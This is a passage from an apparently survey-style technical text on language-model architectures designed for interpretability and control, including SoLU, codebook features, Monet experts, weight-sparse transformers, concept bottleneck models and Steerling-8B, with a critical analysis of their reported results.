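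The average increase was only about 0.1 per cent of the substitutes' combined probability. Changing an ordinary activation had about six times the effect on the substitutes but disturbed the model's predictions about 31 times as much. The added senses also give less control than those in a true Backpack, because $B$ reaches the output without passing through them. Removing a gender sense from $M$, for example, would leave any bias in $B$ unchanged.

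## Sparse and discrete architectures

A Backpack fixes how each component affects the output. A designer can instead limit how many components a network uses at once, or how many connections each one has, and let training determine what each component means and how it affects the output. If only a few components can contribute to each output, each may develop a clearer function.

The obstacle may be superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. The overlap does little harm if few of the concepts occur at the same time. If networks rely on superposition, removing it should make them perform worse.

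### Softmax linear units

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feedforward block, which processes every token's vector separately. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies the output of that function by a second matrix. The numbers that go into this second multiplication are the block's neurons.

The usual function treats each neuron on its own. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes the neurons compete:

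$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The activation function multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction computed with softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. Four neurons with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) stay roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This preserves a concept that depends on one neuron and almost erases one spread thinly over many. The designer fixes only this function, and training determines what each neuron responds to.

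On its own, the new function made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the block's values to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as ordinary ones, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which models had the new function. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent with the new function. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33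 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons, which could be chance.

The normalisation that restored performance also brought back some of what the new function had suppressed. Because it cancels any overall change of scale,

$$\text{LN}\big(\text{SoLU}(x)\big) = \text{LN}\big(x\,e^{x}\big)$$

where $\text{LN}$ is the normalisation and the multiplication on the right is entry by entry. The sum that made the neurons compete has dropped out. A concept spread over many neurons shrinks at first, but if no stronger concept is present, the normalisation enlarges it again.

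One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after normalisation. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which group each example came from. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the design makes some features easier to interpret but may hide others, so someone who looked only at the clear neurons could wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

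They later became more pessimistic about the 60 per cent figure too. Strong activations show what a neuron represents when it is very active but show little about what it represents when it is weakly active, and the new function encourages the two to differ.

The study didn't use the neurons to control the model's output. In a model with one layer, each neuron's effect on the logits is linear if we ignore normalisation, so we can calculate which words it makes more likely. For example, one neuron that responds to base64 text makes random-looking strings of letters more likely and ordinary English words less likely. In deeper models, later layers process a neuron's contribution, so this calculation no longer gives its whole effect.

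### Codebook features

Even a clear neuron can be active to any degree, and a weak activation may mean something different from a strong one. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, removed the degrees. They started with a trained transformer and gave its layers codebooks, which are lists of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes. When part of a layer produces a vector $a$, the codebook compares it with every code $c_i$ by

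$$\text{sim}(a,c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

which measures how closely their directions agree. It then replaces $a$ with the plain sum of the $k$ most similar codes:

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Each code is either on or off, so a choice of eight codes from 10,000 carries at most 91 bits of information. An ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

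The researchers then retrained the network and the codes together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(\hat a, a)$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction error. The second is the mean squared difference between each vector and its replacement. It adjusts only the codes, which otherwise tended to grow and make training unstable. The designer chooses the number of codes and the value of $k$, and training determines what the codes mean.

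The first test used artificial data with known concepts. A machine moved at random among 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to ten others, and a small transformer learned to predict the digits of the state numbers. Its feedforward blocks had only 128 neurons each, but training produced codes for individual states and for many of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. When a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons.

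The researchers then replaced the active codes in the feedforward blocks with codes for another state. The predictions changed almost entirely to those for the new state, so the codes affected the output as their names suggested. But this network used one code per codebook, and only 64 per cent of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary network. A version that used 128 codes at once was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network, but swapping one code among so many would presumably have less effect.

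Tamkin and colleagues retrained a language model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes for each attention head (one of several units that compute a layer's attention in parallel), it predicted the next token correctly 46.7 per cent of the time. The same model without codebooks reached 50.5 per cent, and an ordinary model with 160 million parameters matched the codebook model. The codebook model also ran at about half the normal speed, even with a fast method for finding similar codes.

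To steer the model, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage and picked out by hand those that seemed to represent a topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model wrote. In each codebook that had a code for the topic, they replaced either one or all of the eight active codes with it.

| Topic | Texts that mention it: unchanged model | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
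|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, replacing one code per codebook raised mentions of dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent and of fire from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The topic often appeared only after many words, once it fitted the story.

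These rates are much higher than the Backpack's 35 per cent for topic control, but the two tests differ. The codebook topics were narrower, and the researchers chose them from codes they had already found. The codebook test checked only for words related to the topic, so it didn't measure how much the steering harmed the writing. The steered models had codebooks only in their attention heads, so their feedforward blocks still added ordinary vectors that no code describes.

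Some codes activated on unexpected words. One that seemed to represent fighting could activate on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because attention can bring in information from neighbouring tokens. Anyone monitoring for a concept would then have to check the surrounding words too. According to the survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues, nobody knows how codebooks behave in larger models.

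### Mixtures of experts and Monet

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's feedforward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers mainly use this design to save computation. A router gives each expert $i$ a score, $w_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the token's vector and $w_i$ is learned. It picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and combines the experts' outputs:

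$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

The designer chooses how many experts there are and how many can be active at once. Training determines which tokens go to which expert and what each expert does with them.

Most such models have too few experts for each to handle a single subject. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) raised the number to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take a huge amount of memory, so they built the experts from interchangeable halves. In one version, expert $(i,j)$ is

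$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. There are 512 possible first halves, $U_i$ with $b_i$, and 512 possible second halves, $V_j$ with $b'_j$. Together they make 512 × 512 experts from only 1,024 stored pieces. A second version splits each expert the other way, into a left and a right part, and performed better overall.

Two extra training terms shape the routing. One penalises the model for using some pieces much more than others, much as Mittal and colleagues had suggested for modules that fail to specialise. The other is lowest when the router gives all the weight to a single choice:

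$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[(1-\max_i g^1_{hi}) + (1-\max_j g^2_{hj})\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of routers working in parallel, and $g^1$ and $g^2$ are the weights for the two sets of halves. Both terms encourage the experts to divide the work, but neither specifies which subjects each expert should handle.

The loss in performance was small. The better version of Monet with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1 per cent on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, and an ordinary transformer with 3.8 billion, trained on the same amount of text, averaged 52.0 per cent. With five worked examples given first, the scores were 55.0 and 56.7 per cent.

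Park and colleagues report that different experts hold different knowledge, and that they can remove a subject, a language or toxic writing from the model through its experts without lowering its general performance. *Monet Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers*, an outsider's explanation of the design, gives Python programming and biology as examples of what an expert might learn. If the result holds up, Monet gives designers a kind of control that ordinary transformers lack, because they can block a group of experts without retraining the model.

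Control requires more than stable general performance, because an average over broad tests could hide damage to a neighbouring subject, such as chemistry after someone removes biology. The way a designer removes an expert also matters, since blocking the pair $(i,j)$ affects only that expert, while changing the numbers in $U_i$ affects all 512 experts that share this half.

The names people give to experts can also be imprecise. Park and colleagues present expert 147,040 in one of their models as an expert on chemical compounds. Most of the eight displayed passages that activate it mention compounds, such as sulphur dioxide and carbon tetrachloride, but three are about products or recipes with names like "Formula F2" and "R3". The expert may respond to letters and numbers that look like a formula, whether or not they stand for a substance. Removing it to suppress chemistry could also affect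 text about numbered recipes.

Later studies disagree about how interpretable individual experts are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could detect a concept from a few neurons. In ordinary models, the classifiers usually did badly with one neuron and improved with more. Inside experts, one neuron often worked nearly as well as many. This suggests that using fewer experts at a time reduces superposition. But as AxBench showed for sparse autoencoders, a component that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to introduce it. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) finds several unrelated meanings in each expert, but clear meanings in the routes that tokens take through a model.

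Experts can also specialise in clear categories that a person would not have chosen. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model to reconstruct unlabelled drawings. The experts divided the drawings by visual form more than by subject. With 23 experts, some handled horizontal pencils, others vertical pencils and others pencils at an angle. A designer who wanted to control how the model handles pencils would have to find and adjust several experts.

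Researchers don't yet know whether training can build clear units into a model as reliably as they can extract them after training. *A research bet on SAE like expert architectures*, a progress report on designs that extend Monet, treats this as a bet that could fail.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

The designs described so far limit which parts of a network are active. Even when few neurons are active, they can be densely connected, which makes it hard to trace how one affects another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI therefore limited the connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). (This is not the Gao of the survey.) In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

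Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights largest in magnitude in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training determines which connections survive as well as their strength. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point. All of them were trained on Python code written by other language models.

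The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether each behaviour used a small, separate part of the network. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of neurons and other single channels with the connections between them, that could still do the task. Every component $i$ got an adjustable number $\tau_i$ that switches it on or off:

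$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the component's average activation over the training text. A search then adjusted the switches to keep the task error low with as few components as possible.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing everything outside a circuit left the model able to do the task, and removing only the circuit badly damaged its performance.

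The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A much later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that link its four main parts to the network.

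A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. With detector values of 0 and 1, $m$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens give

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{m}{n}$$

Two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long nested lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail.

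This is unusually strong evidence that people understood a component, because their explanation predicted mistakes nobody had seen. But the researchers chose the three circuits for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the steps that the simplified description leaves out involve another 1,217.

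### The price of sparse weights

For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron can have fewer. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits easy to interpret beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in smaller models, the circuits for harder tasks contain components that serve several functions.

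The larger obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could reduce the difference, but the researchers think these models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody could build a leading model this way.

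They therefore tried using a small sparse model to control a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then chose a component in the sparse model, worked out how its activation would differ if the text were different, and used the bridges to translate that difference into a change to the dense model's activations.

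The researchers tried this on two behaviours of a dense model with four layers. When a quotation opened with a double mark, changing the component for the type of mark sharply increased the probability that the model would close the quotation with a single mark. Changing a component that indicates whether a line should end in a colon made the model more likely to put one after "return True", where it doesn't belong, but this effect was weaker. Both changes worked in the expected direction, but two hand-picked examples can't show how often the method works or what else it disturbs.

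*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies an even smaller unit, the single weight, and tests whether it can have a meaning of its own. It examines OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed its tests, a far larger share than in the dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks weights down into sparse parts to find circuits more efficiently.

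### Which units people can adjust

| Design | What the designer fixes | What training determines | Cost | Control shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | A function that makes neurons compete | What each neuron responds to | Almost none with normalisation, which may hide features | None tested |
| Codebook features | The number of codes and how many are on at once | The codes and their meanings | 410M model predicts like a 160M one, at half speed | Switching states and steering topics |
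| Monet | The number of experts, how they share parts, and the routing rule | Which tokens each expert handles and how | About one or two points on standard tests | Removing subjects, languages and toxic text |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The share of weights that may differ from zero | Which connections survive and what they do | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Two edits to a small dense model |

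People can name at least some units in all four designs, but interpreting a unit is easier than adjusting it. Codes come closest to ready-made controls. Like a sense vector in a Backpack, a code is the same vector in every text, and because it is either on or off, nobody has to guess how strongly to apply it. Unlike a sense vector, a code passes through later layers, so it can raise a word's logit in one context and lower it in another.

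An expert is less predictable because it computes a new vector from each input, so blocking it removes something different in each sentence. Blocking it may be enough to remove a subject altogether, but the effect of doubling its weight would be hard to predict.

Weight-sparse circuits offer the most detailed explanations but, so far, little practical control. The bracket circuit shows that a component can be well understood and still be a poor control. Its depth signal depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the same value can correspond to a nested list in one program and a flat list in another.

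Someone also has to find the right unit after training, as with the gender sense in a Backpack, and that unit may not exist. The researchers could steer towards dragons and football because they had found codes for those topics.

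## Labelling some concepts and letting training find the rest

With a Backpack or a codebook, it is partly a matter of luck whether training produces the control someone wants. A designer who must be able to adjust toxicity, for example, can instead label that concept and any others that seem important, then let training find the rest. The prediction has the form

$$y = f(c, z)$$

where $c$ contains the values of the named concepts and $z$ is a learned remainder that nobody has labelled. The named part gives people controls whose meaning they chose. The remainder supplies what an incomplete list leaves out, which removes the list's ceiling on accuracy.

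However, the network computes both parts from the same input, so $z$ can contain all the information in $c$. Training may therefore settle on $f(c,z) = h(z)$, which ignores the named concepts. Labels don't prevent this, because they make $c$ match what people see in the input but don't make $f$ use $c$. Such a model could predict the concepts and the answers well, yet correcting a concept would not change its answer.

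### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, have no separate remainder. They represent each named concept by a vector instead of a single number, and the extra numbers have room for information missing from the list. For concept $i$, the network computes one vector for "present", $v_i^+$, and another for "absent", $v_i^-$. It then mixes them according to the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present:

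$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-$$

To correct a concept, a person sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. In the four-bird example, correcting the feather score removed the only difference between species C and D. With a concept embedding, the "present" vector for feathers can differ between C and D, and this difference remains after the correction.

But both vectors depend on the picture, so they could both contain everything the output stage needs and be almost identical. Switching between them would then have no effect. To discourage this, training sets a random quarter of the concepts to their true values, so the output stage has to work with corrected concepts too.

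### A remainder that responds to corrections

Other designs keep $z$ separate. For example, one hybrid model from 2023 has a second predictor that reads the network's full internal vector, and the model adds this predictor's output to the concept-based prediction. When a person corrects $c$ in such a design, $z$ normally doesn't change, even if it reflects the same mistake.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the remainder change along with the concepts. Their model, Res-SCBM, describes the logits of the named concepts, $a$, and those of the unnamed values, $b$, by a joint normal distribution. For each input, the network predicts the averages $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the logits vary together. After someone corrects the concepts, the expected logits of the remainder become

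$$\mu_b + \Sigma_{ba}\,\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\,(a_{\text{corrected}} - \mu_a)$$

Suppose a concept has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with one unnamed value. If a correction raises the concept's logit from −1 to 3, the unnamed value's expected logit rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2. An expected logit that started at −1 would end at 1, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 27 to 73 per cent.

Training also includes Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term for errors after correction. Marcou and colleagues tested the model on bird and animal pictures, using concept lists they deliberately shortened.

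| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the animals, Res-SCBM does much better than a linear classifier given the true concepts, so its remainder probably supplies information missing from the list. The bird result is harder to interpret. The 22 true concepts are enough for 84.9 per cent accuracy, so most of the plain bottleneck's errors must come from predicting concepts wrongly. The remainder may be compensating for those errors as well as for gaps in the list. Res-SCBM also beats the ordinary network on birds, but this is weak evidence, because Koh and colleagues' ordinary network classified 82.5 per cent of bird pictures correctly.

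A model with many unnamed values can rely on them instead of the named concepts. In a stress test on the birds, Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unnamed values from 20 to 500. Without the extra training term, correcting more and more concepts then barely changed the accuracy. Corrections helped about as much with 500 unnamed values as with 20 when the term was included. The models predicted the concepts about equally well, so checking only those predictions would not have revealed that the model trained without the term was not using them.

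An unlabelled remainder can also cause mistakes when the list of concepts is complete. The full list of animal concepts is enough to identify every species, yet Res-SCBM still made mistakes after every concept was set to its true value.

The main comparisons don't include a version whose remainder stays fixed during corrections, so we can't tell from them how much the covariance contributes beyond the extra training term. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables, so with 33,000 concepts it would have more than a billion entries for every input.

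### Keeping the concepts out of the remainder

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues took the opposite approach in CB-LLM, the text-writing model they developed alongside their concept-based classifiers. They tried to remove the named concepts from $z$ through adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposing objectives. A small classifier learns to predict the named concept from $z$, while the network learns to produce a $z$ from which the classifier cannot predict it. If this works, the model can express a concept such as positive tone only through its named value, so changing that value should change the text.

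A classifier's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it's gone, since a more powerful classifier might find it. Removing the information completely can also do harm. If most red-winged birds have a striped tail and few other birds do, the stripe is good evidence of red wings, so a remainder that contains no information about red wings can't record the stripe accurately. Res-SCBM keeps such connections and uses them to update the remainder.

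Some bottlenecks have no predefined concepts, such as the one Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2024 and the image classifier in *Discover-then-Name*. These have no named part for the remainder to replace, but the designer can't be sure that toxicity will be among the concepts training finds. An intermediate design is to add unnamed directions to an existing list of concepts and then try to match them with concepts people can name.

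### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs combined labelled and discovered concepts in a much larger model, Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, meaning it learns to fill in masked tokens. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often spans several words.

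At each position, the transformer produces a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass this vector straight to the output layer, which turns it into logits. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as

$$\bar h = \sum_{i=1}^{33{,}732} k_i K_i \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{101{,}196} u_j U_j \;+\; \varepsilon$$

The first sum contains the labelled concepts from the Atlas library, and the second contains concepts that training discovers. Each concept has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, that is the same in every text, and an activation, $k_i$ or $u_j$, that lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the context. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains after subtracting the two sums. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

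The output layer is linear, so the logit of a word $y$ with output vector $W_y$ splits exactly:

$$\text{logit}(y) = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

One labelled concept covers the legal relations between tenants and landlords. Suppose its activation is 0.6 and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "lease" is 2.5. The concept then adds 1.5 to the logit of "lease", and halving its activation lowers that logit by 0.75 if the other parts stay fixed. Because activations are never negative, turning down a concept at this point changes a given word's logit in the same direction in every context, as with a sense in a Backpack. But a concept in Steerling-8B doesn't belong to a particular word, so it can represent a passage's tone or purpose, which don't obviously fit any of a Backpack's senses.

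### How training separates the parts

Besides the usual error in predicting text, training minimises three other terms. The labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines the activations at all the tokens $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$p_i = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$$

The concept loss compares $p_i$ with the label. One strong activation can match a positive label, but so can many weak ones. In a passage of 150 tokens, an activation of 0.02 at every token gives a combined probability of about 95 per cent. A good match with the labels therefore doesn't show that a concept is active where the text expresses it.

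The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises covariance between the labelled and discovered parts. Guide Labs argues that covariance is the right thing to penalise because the output layer adds the parts together. But uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other, so the discovered part could keep expressing a concept after someone turns down its labelled version.

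Two further measures encourage the model to use its concepts. Training randomly discards the residual, 10 per cent of the time in the main run and 30 per cent in a final stage called mid-training. It also replaces some of the model's labelled activations with the label values. This limits leakage, because those activations then give the output layer only the information in the labels. The share replaced starts at 100 per cent and falls to 50 per cent during the main run.

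In a trial with a smaller model, of about 1.5 billion parameters, the words each concept favoured matched its name less closely when the share of activations taken from the labels fell to zero early in training. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 when half the activations continued to come from the labels. The smaller model performed equally well on language tests either way, so a concept's meaning can drift from its name without affecting the model's ordinary performance.

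Mid-training phased out the replacement in Steerling-8B too, because no labels are available when people use the model. The rating stayed at about 3.8, so the concepts seem to have kept the meanings that training had established.

### What the exact split leaves open

The residual is defined as $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, where $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are the sums over labelled and discovered concepts. Substituting this gives

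$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h$$

The rewritten vector is therefore identical to the original, as Guide Labs notes. This would be true even if the concept vectors were random. Removing the whole concept module from the finished model wouldn't change its predictions unless someone wanted to edit a concept. An exact split doesn't show how much useful information the concepts carry. Training has to move that information into them, and only measurements can show whether it did.

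Guide Labs made all the available measurements discussed here, on its own model. Its main one is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* (2026) puts this at over 84 per cent, and the later technical report gives 87.6 per cent after mid-training.

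This share combines the labelled and discovered concepts, so it would be just as high if the labelled ones contributed almost nothing. It also ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative. If the labelled part adds 10 to a logit, the discovered part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 3, the share is 20/23, or 87 per cent, although the two concept parts cancel and the residual supplies the whole logit. There is no reason to think that Steerling-8B usually behaves like this, but the measure can't rule it out.

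A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model, which Guide Labs reports has only a small effect on several standard language tests. Training a model without a residual from the start hurt performance much more. In a trial with the smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, levelled off at around 31 per cent instead of 36. These results are compatible because the finished model was trained mostly with a residual but sometimes without one.

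The removal test is fairly good evidence that the residual isn't responsible for most of the model's performance, at least on those tests. But it doesn't show how much comes from the labelled concepts and how much from the discovered ones, which were trained to reproduce everything the labels missed.

### What the discovered concepts contain

People name the discovered concepts after training by looking at the words each one favours most. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the discovered concepts include British spelling, words for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, most discovered concepts score about 0.20 to 0.30 and most labelled ones about 0.35 to 0.45, but a language model given their top words rated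 both groups about equally crisp.

Most of these examples concern the form of the text, whereas most labels in Atlas describe its subject. Spelling and grammar strongly affect which word can come next, so the discovered part may well account for more of the prediction than the labelled part. The examples also support leaving room for concepts beyond the list, since anyone writing a list could easily forget a concept such as broken Unicode.

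The individual names are less secure. To save memory, Guide Labs builds the discovered concepts' vectors as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$U = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{101{,}196 \times 256}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{256 \times 4{,}096}$$

This makes $U$ about 15 times smaller, but 101,196 concepts now share at most 256 independent directions, so many different combinations of them could produce the same sum. Vectors in so few dimensions have to overlap, and changing one concept can have much the same effect as changing several others, although the company says that giving every concept its own vector avoids superposition. The labelled vectors have to overlap too, because there are 33,732 of them in 4,096 dimensions, or about eight per dimension.

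### Steering with labelled concepts

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the transformer's internal vectors at the masked positions, starting at a chosen layer. Later layers process the addition, so the exact split isn't enough to predict its full effect. The intervention resembles steering an ordinary transformer, except that the vector comes from the model itself.

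This worked unevenly at first. After the main training run, about a third of the less frequent concepts failed to activate at any strength, and the text became noticeably worse. Guide Labs attributes this to the fact that concept vectors had never been added during training. So during mid-training it added four short phases that rewarded the model for activating a concept when its vector was present and for giving more probability to the concept's characteristic words.

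*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test of the released model with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The technical report gives results for 72 concepts before and after mid-training.

| Test | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
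| Nguyen: unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen: steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Before mid-training: written instruction | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training: steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training: steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The built-in concepts can clearly steer the model. They come much closer to matching written instructions than sparse autoencoder features did in AxBench, although the models and tests were different. But steering expressed the concept more strongly while lowering quality, and even after mid-training it only about equalled what a written instruction had achieved before mid-training.

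The harmonic means in the table are calculated from average scores, which can hide failures. If half the texts expressed the concept perfectly but were unreadable, and the other half read perfectly but ignored the concept, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean. Calculating the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging gives 0.963 after mid-training instead of 1.148.

The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which also tagged the text and named the concepts for Atlas, so it may detect its own version of a concept more readily than a person would. The tests measured the quality of the steered text but not whether steering changed unrelated behaviour.

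Suppressing a concept turned out to need a separate technique. The company first tried subtracting the concept's contribution from every word's logit. For a concept about publishing, this lowered words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" as intended, but it also raised unrelated words that the concept had counted against, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The final method subtracts only positive contributions:

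$$\text{logit}(v) \;\to\; \text{logit}(v) - s\,\max(0,\ e_c \cdot W_v)$$

Here $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and $s$ sets the strength. The formula doesn't include the concept's activation $k_c$, so it would make the same words less likely even if the model weren't using the concept. Guide Labs combines this with a push away from the concept in earlier layers. Successful suppression is useful, but it isn't evidence that the concept was responsible for the text.

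### What Steerling-8B costs

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that its average score on seven tests is within about 10 per cent of the average for six open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are modest by current standards. Two of the tests are on mathematics, and leaving them out changes the comparison.

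| Model | Average of all seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of mathematics, which mid-training targeted. Mid-training raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. Without the two mathematics tests, its average is the lowest of the seven models. Its low ranking may have little to do with the concepts, since the models differ in their training data, computation and design.

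To isolate the cost of the concepts, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. It did this both for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict the next token. For the best model size at each budget of $C$ operations, it fitted the error as a power of $C$:

| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | $C^{-0.060}$ | $C^{-0.070}$ |
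| Diffusion | $C^{-0.053}$ | $C^{-0.072}$ |

The company concludes that concepts add a small, fixed penalty instead of one that grows with scale. The exponents do suggest that the penalty isn't growing, but they don't show that it is fixed, because a steeper curve means that the models with concepts are catching up. Guide Labs' explanation is plausible: the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The concept module accounts for about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The curves therefore partly reflect the module's shrinking share of the parameters.

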